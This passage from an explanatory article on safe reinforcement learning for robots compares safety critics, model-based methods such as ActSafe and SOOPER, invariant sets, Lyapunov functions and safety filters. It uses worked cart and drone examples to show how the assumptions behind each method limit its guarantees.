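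The proofs rely on strong assumptions. SafeMDP requires a finite set of states, exact knowledge of where each action leads, a safe starting set, and a safety measure that varies smoothly, with a known $L$ and a bound on its complexity under the Gaussian process. SafeOpt also requires the safe start and the smoothness, but not a model of the robot's motion. If the true $L$ in the tuning example is 4 instead of 2, a gain of 1.3 could score as low as $0.6 - 4 \times 0.3 = -0.6$, even though the algorithm would have declared it safe. The Level I grade for the family is too low for these two methods, but they support the survey's broader view that guarantees come from assumptions. SafeOpt also shows that the prior knowledge doesn't have to be a dynamics model.

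Researchers have used SafeOpt to tune a real quadrotor's controller, but it and its relatives work only for policies with a few parameters. SafeMDP needs terrain that can be divided into a list of states. Neither method can cross an unsafe gap to reach a better region. A later variant called GoSafe is designed to overcome this limit.

### Predicting failure with a critic

For deep RL policies, which can have thousands of parameters, some researchers train a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the chance of eventual failure if the robot takes a given action now and then follows its policy. The critic can learn from labels that mark only whether a state was a failure. Unlike a safety layer, it accounts for what happens after the next step. For the cart with weak brakes, a trained critic could estimate a high risk well before the cart reaches 0.98 m, because earlier carts at that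 speed went on to hit the limit.

Brunke and colleagues describe three methods that use such a critic. SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning) filters out risky actions and picks from the rest. It trains the critic and the policy in simulation, then adapts the policy to a similar task while the critic screens its actions. Its success depends on settings that a designer must first find by searching in simulation. The actions left after filtering may all be poor, so Recovery RL trains a second policy solely to return the robot to safety, and this policy takes over when the critic estimates a high risk. Conservative Safety Critics instead trains the critic to err toward overestimating the chance of failure.

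The survey places all three at only Level I because they decide whether to block an action from a learned estimate, without a model of the robot. If the critic estimates a 5% risk for an action that fails half the time, nothing in the method will catch the mistake. Such mistakes are most likely for unfamiliar actions, where protection matters most. A critic also needs examples of failure to learn from, which means crashing a real or simulated robot. Conservative Safety Critics comes closest to a guarantee, with a proof about the safety of each policy update, but the survey doesn't count this as guaranteeing that the constraint holds with a stated probability at each step. Critics have done well in practice. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) credits SQRL and Recovery RL with strong results, including demonstrations on real hardware.

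### Two newer methods with learned models

ActSafe itself applies the idea behind SafeOpt to whole policies. It learns a model of the robot's dynamics that also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, and it keeps every model $f$ that is still consistent with the data in a set $\mathcal{Q}_n$. In its exploration phase it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}_n}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \|\sigma_n(x_t, u_t)\|\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f' \in \mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi, f') \le d,$$

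where $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty about the next state. In words, it picks the policy that will visit the least understood states, out of those that would meet the cost limit even if the worst plausible model were the true one. As the uncertainty falls, more policies pass the test. After a fixed number of episodes, it turns to the actual task.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy ActSafe uses during learning meets the limit. They assume smooth dynamics of bounded complexity, Gaussian noise and at least one safe policy to start from. This improves on CPO, whose proof allowed an overshoot at every update, but the limit still applies only to an expected total. The proof that ActSafe also finds a nearly optimal policy requires a number of exploration episodes that grows at least with the sixth power of episode length. Doubling the length therefore requires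 at least 64 times as many episodes.

With Gaussian processes as the model, ActSafe had no safety violations while learning about a pendulum and a cart-pole. A version that trusted the model's average prediction earned more reward but was unsafe on the same tasks, which is good evidence that planning for the worst plausible model kept ActSafe safe. For robots that see through a camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and allowed 200,000 steps of initial data collection in which violations didn't count. After that, ActSafe broke the safety limit much less than CPO and two newer methods in Safety Gym tasks. The initial steps were under 5% of the data, but they could be the most dangerous part on a physical robot, and As and colleagues suggest collecting them under supervision.

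Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start instead from a cautious policy that a designer has trained in a simulator or on old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the learner act for as long as this prior policy could still rescue the run. Before each action it checks whether

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(x_t, u_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic forecast of the cost from here on if the robot takes the proposed action and then hands over to the prior policy. With a limit of 5 and a cost so far of 2, a discounted forecast of 2.5 lets the learner go ahead, while one of 3.5 gives control to the prior policy. Because SOOPER counts the cost this run has really had, it avoids the averaging that weakens backward value functions.

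The learner practises in its own model of the robot. A run ends as soon as the prior policy would step in, and the learner then receives a worst-case estimate of the reward that the prior policy would earn. The learner therefore has a reason to avoid situations where the prior policy would step in, unless that policy would do better. This setup also allows a standard RL algorithm to do the training. A bonus for visiting uncertain states replaces ActSafe's separate exploration phase, during which a robot might do its task arbitrarily badly.

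The safety proof assumes known limits on how sharply the dynamics and costs can vary, Gaussian noise, a model with correct uncertainty estimates, and a prior policy that meets the cost limit under every model considered plausible at the start. The experiments used groups of neural networks, whose disagreement is only a rough measure of uncertainty, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. Still, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those the prior policy had trained on.

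Wendl and colleagues also trained the controller on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. The controller chose actions 60 times a second. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the prior policy's reward, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training. This result is valuable because much of the RL evidence on safety during training comes from simulation, but staying within a cost limit doesn't guarantee that the car never touched a tyre. They name constraints that hold with high probability in particular states as a problem for future work.

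## Where the guarantees fall short of control theory's, and what a stronger one requires

The exploration methods with the strongest proofs all rely on prior knowledge, such as a policy that works or a limit on how fast a score can change. Control engineers usually start with more knowledge, so they can prove more. Brunke and colleagues attribute the weakness of most RL guarantees to this difference. Many RL methods state few explicit assumptions about the robot and few constraints, so a proof has little to rely on.

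More trials alone can't make the guarantees as strong as control theory's. If a cart has stopped safely a thousand times from 1 m/s, an engineer still can't be certain it will stop safely from 2 m/s without an assumption that connects the two speeds, such as the brakes delivering the same force at both.

Without such assumptions, the guarantees are weaker. A limit on expected cost applies to an average over whole runs, so any particular run can still include bad steps. According to a summary table in the survey, most of the safe exploration methods satisfy constraints during learning, but none of the risk-averse methods do. The table doesn't show how firm each assurance is. It includes both SafeOpt, which has a high-probability proof, and the safety layer, which relies on a learned one-step prediction.

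The same table has no stability result for any safe exploration method or any method based on constrained MDPs. Only one work in the RL family has one, a drone-racing system that combines learned visual predictions with a model-based controller. A missing result doesn't mean that the robots were unstable, and neither stability nor safety implies the other, as Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) explain in *The Safety Filter*. A drone can circle forever without hitting anything or converging on its target, and even when convergence is guaranteed, the path to the target can go through a wall.

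### Keeping room to brake

A cart at 0.8 m is moving at 2 m/s towards a limit at 1.0 m and can brake at up to 5 m/s². A check covering the next 0.1 s finds no violation, because even without braking the cart would only reach 1.0 m. But stopping from speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ takes $v^2/2a$, which here is 0.4 m, so the cart will come to rest at 1.2 m even if it brakes fully at once.

At 0.8 m the cart satisfied its constraint, yet no action could keep it from breaking the constraint later. Control engineers therefore look for an invariant safe set: a set of states, all within the constraints, from which some controller can keep the robot inside the set despite all the disturbances allowed for. For a cart moving towards the limit, the set is

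$$\Omega_{\text{safe}} = \left\{(x, v) :\ x + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le 1.0\right\}.$$

At 0.8 m, the set allows a speed of at most $\sqrt{2 \times 5 \times 0.2} = 1.41$ m/s. Under full braking, $x + v^2/2a$ stays constant until the cart stops, so a cart inside the set can always stay there by braking fully. A controller that keeps the next state in the set at every step therefore always satisfies the constraint, even though it checks only one step ahead.

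This argument depends on having the right value of $a$. If the brakes provide only 4 m/s², a cart that passes 0.8 m at the permitted 1.41 m/s will stop at 1.05 m. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the brakes is false. An engineer who knows only that the braking lies between 4 and 6 m/s² can compute the set for 4 m/s², which lowers the permitted speed at 0.8 m to 1.26 m/s. A wider range with a lower minimum would require the cart to go slower still.

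Brunke and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions are hard to verify before a robot operates, and they list this as an open challenge. Their examples of such assumptions are a known limit on how sharply the dynamics can vary and a known bound on disturbances. A bound covers conditions the robot hasn't met yet, so a test can refute it but not confirm it. This weakens the contrast with RL, although a stated bound at least gives an inspector something to check.

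Hsu and colleagues argue that a guarantee rules out only a specified kind of failure, and only under stated conditions. This is their reply to a related complaint, that engineers who seek guarantees are chasing "absolute safety". Makers of self-driving cars likewise define an operational design domain, which may restrict a car to certain roads, weather or times of day. For the cart, "brakes of at least 4 m/s²" would be part of that domain.

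### Learning inside a stable region

The model-based RL method that Felix Berkenkamp and co-authors published in 2017 combines learning with a proof of this kind. It uses a Lyapunov function in the original, control-theoretic sense: a function $L(x)$ that works like energy, being zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If the policy makes $L$ fall at every step,

$$L(x_{k+1}) < L(x_k),$$

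the robot must approach the target. The states from which it is sure to get there form the region of attraction.

If a robot's dynamics are partly unknown, its next state can't be computed exactly. The method therefore learns the unknown part with a Gaussian process and estimates the region cautiously to allow for the model's uncertainty. Suppose that $L$ is the size of a drone's tilt error and the model predicts that the policy will halve the error at each step. If the prediction for an error of 0.5 is uncertain by 0.3, the error could grow to 0.55, so the state doesn't qualify. If more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.1, the next error is at most 0.35, and the state qualifies as long as all states with a smaller error do too.

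According to Brunke and colleagues, the method picks the policy with the largest estimated region and explores the most uncertain states inside it. Each visit improves the model, which can enlarge the region. SafeOpt expands a safe range in a similar way, but this method applies to a moving robot and guarantees stability with high probability. The designer must supply a safe starting policy, limits on how sharply the dynamics can vary, and the Lyapunov function. The practical version uses a discrete set of states to keep the computation manageable, which preserves the stability guarantee but makes exploration less efficient. Stability implies that the robot stays within its constraints only if the region lies within them.

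### Filtering a learned policy

A safety filter can be added to a policy that has no notion of safety. It solves

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{learn}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar f(x,u) + \hat f(x,u,w) \in \Omega_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ for every } \hat f \in \mathbb{D},$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ contains all the model errors and disturbances that the designer allows for. The safety layer minimises the same quantity. The filter's constraint is much stronger, because the next state has to be in the invariant set whichever of those errors occurs.

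Finding $\Omega_{\text{safe}}$ is the hard part. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the most thorough approach, treats the problem as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance, and computes the largest set of states from which the controller can keep the system safe. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. With 100 grid values per variable, six variables give $10^{12}$ states, and a drone usually has twelve.

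Control barrier functions avoid the grid. The designer finds a function $B(x)$ that is zero or more exactly in the safe set, and the filter limits how fast $B$ may fall:

$$\dot B \ge -\alpha B.$$

For the cart, one can use $B = 1.0 - x - v^2/2a$, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. With $a = 5$ and $\alpha = 10$ per second, a cart moving at 1 m/s may coast at 0.8 m but not accelerate. At 0.85 m it must brake at half strength, and at 0.9 m at full strength. The filter slows the cart gradually instead of stepping in at the last moment. But for a complicated robot, finding a valid $B$ is still a research problem. If the filter learns how the unknown dynamics affect $\dot B$, an error in that estimate can let an unsafe action through.

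Before a predictive safety filter passes an action on, it searches for a plan that starts with that action, respects the constraints throughout and ends in a simple safe condition, such as standing still. This means it doesn't need an explicit description of the safe set. If no such plan exists, the filter changes the action as little as possible until one does. When it can't find any plan, it can use the rest of the last valid one. The cart could not have reached 0.8 m at 2 m/s under such a filter, because the filter would have changed an earlier request to accelerate that left no plan to stop. The filter must solve an optimisation problem at every time step.

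### What the control methods did with less data

Brunke and colleagues tested one method from each of their three families in simulation. For RL, they compared PPO with and without a safety layer. For the family that learns uncertain dynamics, they used model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, applies the first action and replans. Their version learns the model's errors with a Gaussian process and keeps the plan away from the constraints by a margin that depends on the remaining uncertainty.

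A tutorial example in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) shows how such a margin works. A simulated car on hilly ground has a speed limit of 0.6, and the controller must choose a plan with

$$|v| + \beta\sigma \le 0.6,$$

where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the predicted speed. If $\sigma$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 2, the planned speed can be at most 0.5. With $\beta = 0$ the car broke the limit. Raising $\beta$ to 2 reduced the violations but made the car do its task less well, and extra data from ground it hadn't yet covered won back some of the lost performance without violations.

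In the survey's test, a quadrotor had to stabilise itself without crossing a diagonal boundary. The controllers used a model that overstated the drone's mass and moment of inertia by 50%. An ordinary predictive controller predicted that full thrust would produce a shallow path, as it would for a heavier drone, but the real path soon crossed the boundary. The learning version used 800 recorded pairs of states and actions, or 80 seconds of flight, and did not cross the boundary.

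Brunke and colleagues tested a predictive safety filter by putting it behind a mediocre PPO policy for the cart-pole. The policy broke the constraints without the filter but not with it. The filter intervened mostly near the edge of the constraints or of the set of states from which it could still keep the system safe. They present this only as a proof of concept, and say that none of their three tests is meant to show that one approach is better than another.

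The same seven authors made a more direct comparison with their benchmark software, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021). PPO and another standard RL algorithm needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated data to match the untrained Gaussian-process controller. That controller then reached its best performance with at most a tenth of the RL methods' data. On the cart-pole, the controller and a learned barrier-function filter also needed far fewer examples to reduce constraint violations than PPO with a safety layer did. After training, all three kept to the constraints about equally well, and better than plain PPO.

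Yuan and colleagues say the control methods needed less data largely because they had a prior model, with the right equations but overestimated parameters. The RL methods had none. The comparison therefore shows how much a decent model helps, but not which method would do better for a robot that nobody knows how to model. The prior model also helped the model-based controllers handle changes in the pole's length better than plain PPO did, but they were no better at handling noise in the actions.

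The quadrotor had to follow a path that ran outside its permitted area, so it could not both track the path and obey the constraints. The Gaussian-process controller found a compromise that met the constraints, while PPO with the safety layer struggled to balance the two aims. Yuan and colleagues call the task "impossible", and it is a harsh test for the safety layer, which looks only one step ahead. All of these results come from simulations.

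### Training with the filter switched on

Brunke and colleagues warn that a filter separate from the learner can cause chattering, in which the robot jerks rapidly back and forth. This can happen when the policy keeps choosing actions that would take the robot out of the safe set and the filter keeps correcting them.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure-eight. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone again could not track it perfectly without violating them. A plain PPO policy scored 222 out of 250 without a filter and 200 with a predictive filter. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because the unfiltered policy earned some of its reward outside the limits.

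The researchers then trained PPO with the filter in place, penalised the policy for each correction, and started every episode from a state the filter could certify. The resulting policy scored 214 with the filter on. But a policy trained with a simple penalty for violations scored 210 under the same filter, and the scores varied by about 14, so the gain in the finished policy is small.

The benefit is much clearer during training. With all three changes, 0.22% of training steps violated a constraint, compared with 67% for the best policy trained without them. The remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the constraints so that the filter's calculation always had a solution. Constrained policy optimization and the safety layer didn't converge on these tasks.

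Filtering made each training step take about five times as long, although the learner needed fewer steps. The learner also came to depend on the filter, and one policy's score fell from 214 to 31 when the filter was removed. A designer who trains this way has to keep the filter permanently or penalise corrections more heavily, which made the policies less dependent on it.

The team also trained policies in simulation and flew them on a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. With the filter on during flight, the policy trained with it scored 316 out of 375, the one trained with a violation penalty scored 312, and plain PPO scored 264. The filter's proof rests on an unverified assumption that the model's error stays within a bound at every step. The measured errors included many outliers and reached 0.127, but the researchers set the bound at 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. Because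 some measured errors already exceeded the bound, the hard guarantee didn't strictly cover the flights.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering need not reduce performance in the long run if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter substitutes a safe action for any that would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set, and leaves all others unchanged. The robot can therefore carry out every safe policy and no unsafe ones, so a learner that finds the best policy under the filter has found the best safe policy. The theorem also requires every episode to start in the safe set and the dynamics to stay the same over time. It gives no estimate of how long learning will take.

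If this is right, the bad behaviour that Brunke and colleagues warn about comes from training without the filter or from using an imperfect one. But Hsu and colleagues say that computing a perfect filter is infeasible for most robots of practical interest. In the cart example, if the designer assumes braking of 4 m/s² and the true value is 5, the filter forbids safe speeds between 1.26 and 1.41 m/s at 0.8 m, and the best safe policy may need them.

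Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. One used a neural network to predict whether an action was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or an ordinary RL algorithm. The other simulated each proposed action followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the simulated car came to a safe stop. It had no violations in five repetitions of each of two tasks. Both filtered learners performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones. The learner with the simulation filter did better on a task that rewarded fast circling near a wall, probably because it lost less time to crashes. This supports the claim that a learner can be both safe and effective, but the simulation check is reliable only if the simulator is accurate. For a real car, the filter would need a bound on the difference between the simulator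 and the car.

### Where researchers draw the line now

In 2026, Schoellig and colleagues drew much the same boundary as the survey. They write that RL without a model has no intrinsic guarantees, while RL with a learned model can obtain them from Lyapunov functions, barrier functions or filters. They treat constrained MDPs as a relaxed form of safety, which gives up strict invariance for guarantees about averages or probabilities. Schoellig and Siqi Zhou also co-wrote the 2021 survey, so the 2026 overview is not independent support for its view. Schoellig and colleagues also acknowledge problems on the control side, where reliable uncertainty bounds for Gaussian processes are often hard to obtain or too conservative to be useful, and engineers often soften constraints because strict ones leave the robot with no feasible action.

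Hsu and colleagues leave more room for learning. They agree that a neural network that predicts whether actions are safe gives no guarantee by itself. But a learned emergency policy can support one if the filter checks, before each action, that the policy would bring the robot to safety under every disturbance allowed for. On their view, whether a component was learned matters less than whether its output is checked using a sound model. If the emergency policy is poor, the check fails more often and the robot moves more slowly or acts more conservatively, but it stays safe as long as the bounds on the disturbances hold.

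Someone also has to specify what the filter should prevent. In the semantic safety filter that Brunke and co-authors described in 2024, a large language model does part of this job by proposing which situations would be unsafe, such as a robot arm carrying water over a laptop. Barrier functions then keep the arm out of those situations, but they can enforce only the constraints they are given. If the language model leaves out the laptop, the arm may carry water over it without violating any constraint that the filter checks.
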